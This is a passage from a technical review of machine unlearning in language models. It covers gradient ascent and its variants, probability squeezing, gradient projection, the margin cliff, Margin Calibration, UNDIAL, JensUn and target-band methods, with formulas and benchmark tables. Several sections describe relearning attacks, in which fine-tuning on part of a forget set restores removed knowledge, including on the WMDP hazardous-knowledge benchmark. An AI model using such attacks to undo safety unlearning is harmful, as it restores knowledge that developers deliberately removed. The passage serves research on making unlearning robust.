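| Likeliest alternative | 0.30 | +0.13 | 0.599 | +0.085 |
| Second alternative | 0.15 | +0.04 | 0.300 | −0.047 |
| Third alternative | 0.05 | +0.01 | 0.100 | −0.036 |

Early on, all three alternatives gain probability from $y$. Later, $y$ has almost no probability left, and 98% of the probability gained by the most likely alternative comes from the other two. GA is then suppressing tokens that were not meant to be forgotten.

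*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends this analysis, adds that the effect is stronger when the model is already confident, as pretrained language models usually are. It can also spread to other prompts, depending on how similar they are in the model's internal representation. In one experiment, a model was given ten passes of ordinary training, then trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During DPO, even random strings of words lost probability much faster than under ordinary training at the same learning rate, while the most probable token at each position gained probability. The thesis connects this to models that repeat phrases, so squeezing probably also explains why a model that collapses under GA repeats a single word.

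The thesis's mathematical analysis covers one step at a time and treats the model's features as fixed. Under these assumptions, raising one answer to a prompt while lowering another cancels the effect. But the effect returned in a simulation with a 16-token vocabulary and many such pairs, where the two answers in each pair soon diverge and no longer share a context. A retain term in unlearning offers even less direct protection, since it usually trains on different prompts.

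### Shrinking weights and squeezing

Weighting GA by $p_y$ multiplies every change in the table by $p_y$. The early changes halve and the late ones become a thousand times smaller, but at each step the changes across alternatives keep the same proportions. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for training that directly minimises the probability of a wrong token, where each alternative's logit rises in proportion to $p_y p_v$. A shrinking weight should therefore prevent most of the late damage but leave the early shift towards likely alternatives in place.

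Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested such a weight in preference training. Their gate multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s - 0.1)}}$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is close to 1 when $s$ is well above 0.1 and falls to 0.7% as $s$ approaches zero. The table shows how average log-probabilities changed on Pythia-410M, a small language model.

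| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Some of the improvement comes from suppressing the rejected answer less. But under DPO, unrelated answers lost slightly more than the rejected answer, while with the gate they lost only a fifth as much as the rejected answer, which suggests that the gate also changes where the probability goes. A method that weakened the rejected term on a fixed schedule, regardless of the answer's probability, left unrelated answers at −25.1. The gate also keeps the training signal for the preferred answer strong for longer. This may account for part of the benefit, and a plain forget loss has no equivalent effect.

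*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tracked the probabilities of alternative answers during the 10% TOFU unlearning task. Under both GA and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the most likely alternatives became more probable at first. GA later lowered their probabilities as the model broke down, but NPO kept them high for the rest of the run. As the formula predicts for a weight that fades, the NPO model avoids the destructive late stage but keeps the early shift, much of it towards rewordings of the forgotten answer.

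As a remedy, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes suppressing the alternatives too. One version replaces the single forgotten token with a blended target, which puts a share $b$ of the forgetting on the model's $k$ most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and the rest on the original token. But if those $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, the logit gradient is almost exactly $(1-b)$ times GA's, so the blend shrinks the step but barely changes its direction. It can change the direction much only where the model is less certain.

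A second version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, which does introduce new directions. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 0.26, close to guessing, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.54. With similar forgetting, MMLU fell to 0.52 for the blended target, 0.48 for weighted gradient ascent and 0.44 for NPO. Suppressing more answers thus did less damage to general knowledge, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of squeezing from that of tuning.

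### Turning the step

If the direction is at fault, a program can correct it before updating the model. *PCGrad*, a method from multi-task learning, removes the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. In unlearning, a conflict means that $g_R^\top g_F > 0$, so that ascent on the forget set would raise the retain loss. The program then replaces the forget gradient with

$$g_F' = g_F - \frac{g_R^\top g_F}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R$$

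which is at right angles to $g_R$. A small step along $g_F'$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, and it still raises the forget loss unless the two gradients are parallel. If they are parallel, as in the model with one shared feature, nothing remains of the forget gradient and the model stays where it is. That is close to the right answer there, because retraining would hardly have moved it.

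Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, adapted PCGrad to prioritize retention over forgetting. They also introduced SAGO, which combines the two gradients under a constraint on their signs and stays closer to the retain gradient. When they used SimNPO with a retain term on the WMDP biology task, the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU performance with the plain sum of gradients, 94.0% with PCGrad and 96.0% with SAGO, at comparable levels of forgetting.

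Xiao and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the gradients matters more than the balance between the losses. The gain they report is substantial, but their baseline looks weak. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, SimNPO with a retain term kept about 76% of the original MMLU score without any projection. The further gain from SAGO is small compared with the difference between the two baselines.

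PCGrad protects only the average loss on the retained examples in a batch. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A step along $(1, -1)$ is at right angles to their average, so PCGrad allows it, but it raises the first example's loss as much as it lowers the second's. The protection also holds only for small steps, and Adam can undo it by rescaling each parameter's update separately.

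*Orthogonal-gradient* unlearning protects every retained prediction at once. It restricts the update to directions at right angles to the gradients of all the retained predictions. Such directions are sure to exist only in an *overparameterised* model, which has more parameters than predictions to protect. For linear regression, this restriction leads exactly to the retrained reference. Suppose training picks the smallest parameter vector $\theta$ that fits all the data perfectly, and let $P_R$ be the projection onto the span of the retained inputs. Then

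$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = P_R\,\theta$$

The projection does not change predictions on the retained data, and the smallest vector that fits the retained data must lie in that span. Unlearning therefore means deleting the component of $\theta$ that is not needed to fit the retained data.

For example, take a retained input $(1, 0)$ and a forgotten input $(0.6, 0.8)$, both with a target of 1. The original solution is $\theta = (1, 0.5)$, and projection gives $(1, 0)$. The retained prediction is still 1, while the forgotten one falls from 1 to 0.6, the value implied by the retained example alone. GA on the squared loss could not leave the original solution, because the error, and so the gradient, is zero there. After a slight disturbance it could move along $(0.6, 0.8)$, but this would also change the retained prediction, and nothing would stop the forgotten prediction at 0.6.

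TOFU's retain set has 3,600 question–answer pairs with about 40 tokens per answer, so protecting just the correct tokens means storing 144,000 gradients. For a language model with seven billion parameters, that is about $10^{15}$ numbers, and they go out of date as the weights change. In practice, a program can therefore protect only a sample of the retained predictions. Any other prediction is safe only to the extent that its gradient lies in the span of the sampled gradients.

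## What shrinking weights leave behind

A redescending push helps protect the rest of the model, but it may fade while the answer can still be recovered, much as redescending estimators lose some precision on clean data. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) warns of a similar drawback to upper limits on the gradient, which stabilise training but can leave sensitive information in place.

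The usual test for leftover knowledge is *relearning*. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on part of the forget set, then asks about the rest, because the model can answer questions about the examples it was just trained on even if it had kept no trace of them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses this design and cites a 2024 evaluation in which leading methods let more than 88% of the knowledge return.

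### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues looked for a property of the unlearned model that predicts how much will return. They use the *answer margin*, which compares the correct token $y_t$ with its strongest competitor:

$$m(t) = \log p(y_t) - \log \max_{v \ne y_t} p(v)$$

The margin is positive when the model gives the correct token the highest probability. If the correct token has a probability of 2% and the likeliest alternative 30%, the margin is −2.7. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict even for a model that never saw the answer, so Yin and colleagues take the margin only where the model is least certain, and average it over the forget set. The *cliff gap* is this average minus the same average for the retrained reference. A positive gap means the unlearned model still favours the correct token more than the reference does.

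They measured the gap for 14 methods on the 10% TOFU task, using Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 cases, a pattern they call the *margin cliff*. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had collapsed. On the smallest model, the reference's margin was −4.0, so it typically gave the right token about 1/55 of the probability of the strongest competitor. The unlearned models' margins were between −2.3 and −0.1, so for them this ratio ranged from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths.

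Eight of the 14 methods are Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) or variants of it, which limits the panel's variety. The panel also leaves out weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which pushed answers below the reference's level in other experiments. The cliff hardly appeared on MUSE's news articles, where 11 of 13 methods ended within about 1.1 of the reference's margin.

For the relearning test, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned small adapters on 20 forget examples. The one-billion-parameter models' answers to the other forget questions then had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.41, which measures how much wording they shared with the correct answers. Before fine-tuning, a model unlearned with gradient difference gave the name of an invented author from Taipei as "Chen Wei". Afterwards it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. But TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so one of the fine-tuning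 examples may have contained that name.

Models with larger gaps recovered more, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three model sizes. These figures pool the 14 unlearned models with 14 versions treated with Yin and colleagues' remedy (12 or 13 at the largest size), and the two groups differ in both gap and recovery. The correlation is weaker within each group. For the smallest model, the published values give about 0.60 among the original models and 0.74 among the treated ones. Gradient difference had the lowest margin of the original 14 but recovered slightly more than average.

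Recovery after unlearning does not prove that the model had retained the knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) attacked ten image classifiers that had been retrained without one class, and their accuracy on that unseen class rose from zero to between 12 and 54%. A fair test therefore needs a retrained model as a control. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* included one on TOFU, fine-tuning every model on the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent (GA) or NPO rapidly regained the answers, while the retrained model resisted relearning better than any of the unlearned ones. Some trace of the forget set had evidently survived unlearning, even under GA, whose weights do not shrink.

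### The stationarity argument

Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to the balance of forces at the end of training. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so lowering a forgotten token's probability raises the loss on similar retained text, and the retain term pushes the probability back up. If the forget term's push fades, the two forces can balance while the token is still fairly likely.

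Suppose that the pull on a token's logit is constant at 0.05 and that the token starts with a probability of 0.9:

| Forget loss | Push | Resting probability |
|---|---|---|
| GA | $1-p$ | none, falls without limit |
| WGA, $\alpha=1$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 |
| WGA, $\alpha=5$ | $p^5(1-p)$ | 0.70 |

The theorem itself is more general and assumes more. It takes for granted that the retain term keeps the average log-odds of the correct tokens, $\ell$, above some floor $\ell_*$. No competitor can have a probability above $1-p$, so every margin satisfies

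$$m(t) \ge \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Averaging gives a cliff gap of at least $\ell_* - m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's average margin. The gap is therefore positive if the floor $\ell_*$ is higher than that margin.

The proof does not use the shape of the forget loss, so the explanation depends almost entirely on the assumed floor. A fading push makes a floor plausible, but Yin and colleagues argue this informally and do not derive the floor's height. They report that the measured log-odds exceeded the reference's margin in 34 of the 42 cases, but this adds little evidence because the log-odds are only a lower bound on margins they had already measured directly.

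In four of the methods, the push does not fade with the token's probability: gradient difference, RMU, UNDIAL and PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. They account for 12 of the 42 cases, and 11 of those 12 also ended above the reference. On the smallest model, gradient difference stopped at −2.3 and NPO at −2.0. Yin and colleagues assume the floor for the four methods without a fading push. A redescending push may be one cause of the cliff, but it cannot be the only one. A strong retain term or a short run could produce the same result.

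Yin and colleagues also argue that longer training would not help, because it does not move the resting point. This argument holds only if the runs had already reached that point.

### Margin Calibration

Their remedy, *Margin Calibration*, is a short extra round of training that can follow any unlearning method. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it adds a smoothed hinge loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\left(1+e^{\kappa\,(m(t)-m_{\mathrm{ref}}(t))}\right), \qquad \kappa = 5$$

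The margin equals the difference between two logits, because the softmax denominators cancel. Apart from the factor $1/T$, the push on the correct token's logit is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(m(t)-m_{\mathrm{ref}}(t))}}$$

whatever the token's probability. It is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.007 when the margin is 1 below. So this push does fade, but around the reference's level instead of around zero probability. A second term keeps the model's predictions on general instructions close to the reference's, and the original unlearning loss continues to run.

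On the smallest model, Margin Calibration lowered the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, with an improvement for all 14 methods. It also did better in every other setting tested, and with up to 100 relearning examples. The price was a fall in TOFU model utility from 0.27 to 0.11, measured with the same evaluation program before and after. (The main results show a steeper fall, from 0.44, because they mix two programs.)

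Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, look much better at the larger sizes. Eleven of the 14 methods stayed within 0.02 of their earlier score on the three-billion-parameter model and within 0.03 on the eight-billion-parameter model. The next table shows one typical method and three of the worst cases, including CRNPO, a variant of NPO. Random guessing on MMLU scores 0.25.

| Method | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
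|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 → 0.27 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| CRNPO | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| JensUn | 0.48 → 0.45 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.67 → 0.24 |

MMLU can miss damage that TOFU's utility score detects. As *Unlearning That Lasts* points out, a model only has to rank the answer options, so it can do well even if it can't write a coherent reply. Before the relearning attack, the treated gradient-difference model answered the question about the Taipei author with a string of question marks and apostrophes.

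This makes the relearning scores harder to interpret, because a broken model reproduces little text of any kind. In the paper's ablation, plain GA had the lowest overlap after relearning (0.04), but its utility was zero. Margin Calibration's robustness may also come partly from damage that relearning on 20 examples cannot repair.

The treated models also went far past their target. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 31 below the reference's, with NPO 4 below and gradient difference 91 below. A detector that uses the loss to predict whether an example was in the training data had an AUC of 0.85 before the treatment and 0.17 after it. Chance is 0.5, so an attacker who reverses the detector's predictions gets an AUC of 0.83, almost as high as before the treatment.

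When Yin and colleagues stopped the treatment of gradient difference earlier, at a gap of −2, −5 or −10, utility was zero each time. Weighting the general-instruction term more heavily doubled that method's utility from 0.11 to 0.22 and cut overlap after relearning from 0.16 to 0.05. Relaxing the hinge on tokens that the reference model predicts easily raised utility from 0.21 to 0.29 for NPO but lowered it from 0.11 to 0.04 for gradient difference, whose own loss was still active.

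Since a real deployment has no retrained reference, Yin and colleagues also tried the original model's margins as the target. Relearning overlap was 0.20, nearly as good as with the retrained reference, and mean utility was 0.07. But an unlearned model is already below those margins, so the hinge is mostly inactive and most of the forgetting comes from the original unlearning loss. This target helped all 14 methods, which seems to conflict with the claim that more training on the same loss is useless. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have tested Margin Calibration.

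### Targets set by hand

Other losses have a finite target that needs no reference model. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the original model's logit for the forgotten token and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. If $q$ is the token's new target probability, the push is $p-q$. The push is zero when $p=q$ and reverses when $p<q$, so the loss raises the token's probability if it has fallen too far.

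The subtraction lowers the token's log-odds by exactly $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 3$, a token that starts at 0.99 has a target of 0.83 and would still be the most likely token, while one that starts at 0.9 has a target of 0.31. With $\gamma = 10$, the targets are 0.004 and 0.0004. These targets need not match what a retrained model would predict.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, using passages it had memorised. The table shows how much of the passages' wording the model still reproduced and how closely its other writing resembled human text, measured by the MAUVE score.

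| Method and strength | Memorised wording | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| GA, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| NPO, 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma=3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma=10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma=30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 |

Mild NPO did as well as mild UNDIAL, but doubling NPO's strength ruined the model, while tripling UNDIAL's $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 changed almost nothing. A finite target therefore makes the method much easier to tune, though thorough forgetting still reduced text quality by more than a third.

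An independent test, *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), found that UNDIAL is far from selective. With forget sets assembled by text search, UNDIAL suppressed 98% of the targeted content on average, compared with 33% for RMU and 10.5% for SimNPO. But it also suppressed 79 to 86.5% of the material that the three models should have kept.

JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to reply "No idea". It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the model's prediction and the refusal. If the refusal's next token has probability $q$, the gradient's total size over all the logits is

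$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy. At $q = 0.001$ these are 0.007 and 2.0, so JensUn starts gently, when the retain term's gradient is still zero. The gradient shrinks again as the refusal becomes certain.

*Unlearning That Lasts* tested relearning on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 questions about little-known historical events. A language model judged the answers, and a fact counted as remembered if any of several phrasings of the question got a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of facts remembered, first for models unlearned for 200 steps and then for 400.

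| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 / 1 | 51 / 48 | 53 / 53 |
| RMU | 12 / 11 | 14 / 14 | 24 / 23 |
| JensUn | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 23 / 3 |

Half the facts came back when a model unlearned with gradient difference was trained further, even though the unlearning had seemed thorough. For JensUn, doubling the number of unlearning steps cut recovery from 23% to 3%. JensUn also resisted recovery when the attacker had part of the forget set. After 1,000 steps of training on two of the five topics, the model recalled 15% of the facts about the other three.

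In Yin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, JensUn's overlap after relearning was 0.45, worse than average. But the model had barely forgotten anything before the attack, when its extraction strength was still 0.68. The loss may be part of the reason. It trains the model to predict each later token of the refusal from the refusal so far, so it never directly acts on how the model continues the true answer after its first words. Extraction strength and the answer margin are both measured with those first words supplied.

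Leftover knowledge can also come from the choice of training questions. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B. They trained each method on an older set of questions and then on a new set that also asks about each fact in reverse, giving the answer and asking for the event. The table shows the percentage of facts that the model still revealed on at least one test question, and the percentage of retained questions it answered correctly.

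| Method | Old questions: remembered | New questions: remembered | Retained, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 45 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 47 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 49 |

NPO went from 96% to 12% with the same loss, so its shrinking weights were not the reason most of those facts had remained. The study shares several authors with *Unlearning That Lasts*, so it is not an independent check on JensUn, but it does report that JensUn's replies often drift from the refusal into irrelevant text.

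### The missing targets

If the goal is to imitate the retrained reference, the push on each example should fall to zero when the example's loss reaches the reference's. For hazardous knowledge, a developer may prefer to push further. Matching the reference is difficult because nobody knows its loss on an example without retraining, and that loss differs from one example to the next. A single stopping time therefore leaves some examples under-forgotten and pushes others too far. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *missing targets* problem.

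The right loss on the forget set can be very close to the original model's. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that, for a model that predicts the properties of materials, the original loss on the forget set was already 93% of the retrained model's. An ideal method would have increased it by about 7%, but thirty steps of GA raised it to 308% of the retrained model's loss.

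Georgiev and colleagues try to predict the missing values. They estimate a coefficient $\beta_i$ for the effect of each training example $i$ on the model's output for a given input. For a training set $S$ and forget set $F$, the predicted output after retraining is

$$\hat f(S \setminus F) = \hat f(S) - \sum_{i \in F}\beta_i$$

They then fine-tune the model to match these predictions on both forgotten and retained examples. On image classifiers, this worked nearly as well as matching the outputs of an actual retrained model, and it came close to full retraining with far less computation. The obstacle for language models is estimating the coefficients. Estimating them directly requires training many models on random subsets of the data, and influence-based estimates, which take less computation, are unreliable in large networks.

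A simpler option is to take the target from data the model has never seen. *FaLW* (2026) does this for image classifiers by comparing the model's confidence in each image to be forgotten with the distribution of its confidence in unseen images. Before unlearning, confidence in the images to be forgotten is unusually high, and the method adjusts each image's weight according to how far its confidence still deviates from that distribution.

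*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It records the losses on unseen texts and uses two quantiles, such as the 50th and 90th percentiles, as the lower and upper limits of a target band. The push on a forget example is close to GA's when the example's loss is below the band, fades inside the band, and can reverse above it.

On the 5% TOFU task, the method did about as well as gradient difference while using retain examples only at every tenth step. This was a mild test, since the original model gave a typical answer token a probability of only 37%. On MUSE's news articles, few examples settled in the band. After 40 steps, 57.5% of the examples were below it, 12.5% were inside and 30% were above. Ten steps later, 56% were above and 16% were inside. With a different random seed, 93% were still below the band after 50 steps.

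An example can still move after its own push vanishes, because the updates for the other examples change the same parameters. Reversing the push above the band reduced overshooting somewhat. Without the reversal, 79.5% of the examples had overshot after 50 steps.

The band's reliability also depends on the sample of unseen texts used to set it. By a standard bound that Yao cites, 100 texts fix a percentile to within about 14 points with 95% confidence, so a target meant to be the median could lie anywhere from the 36th to the 64th percentile. A larger sample narrows that range, but it cannot correct for unseen texts that are easier or harder to predict than the forgotten ones.
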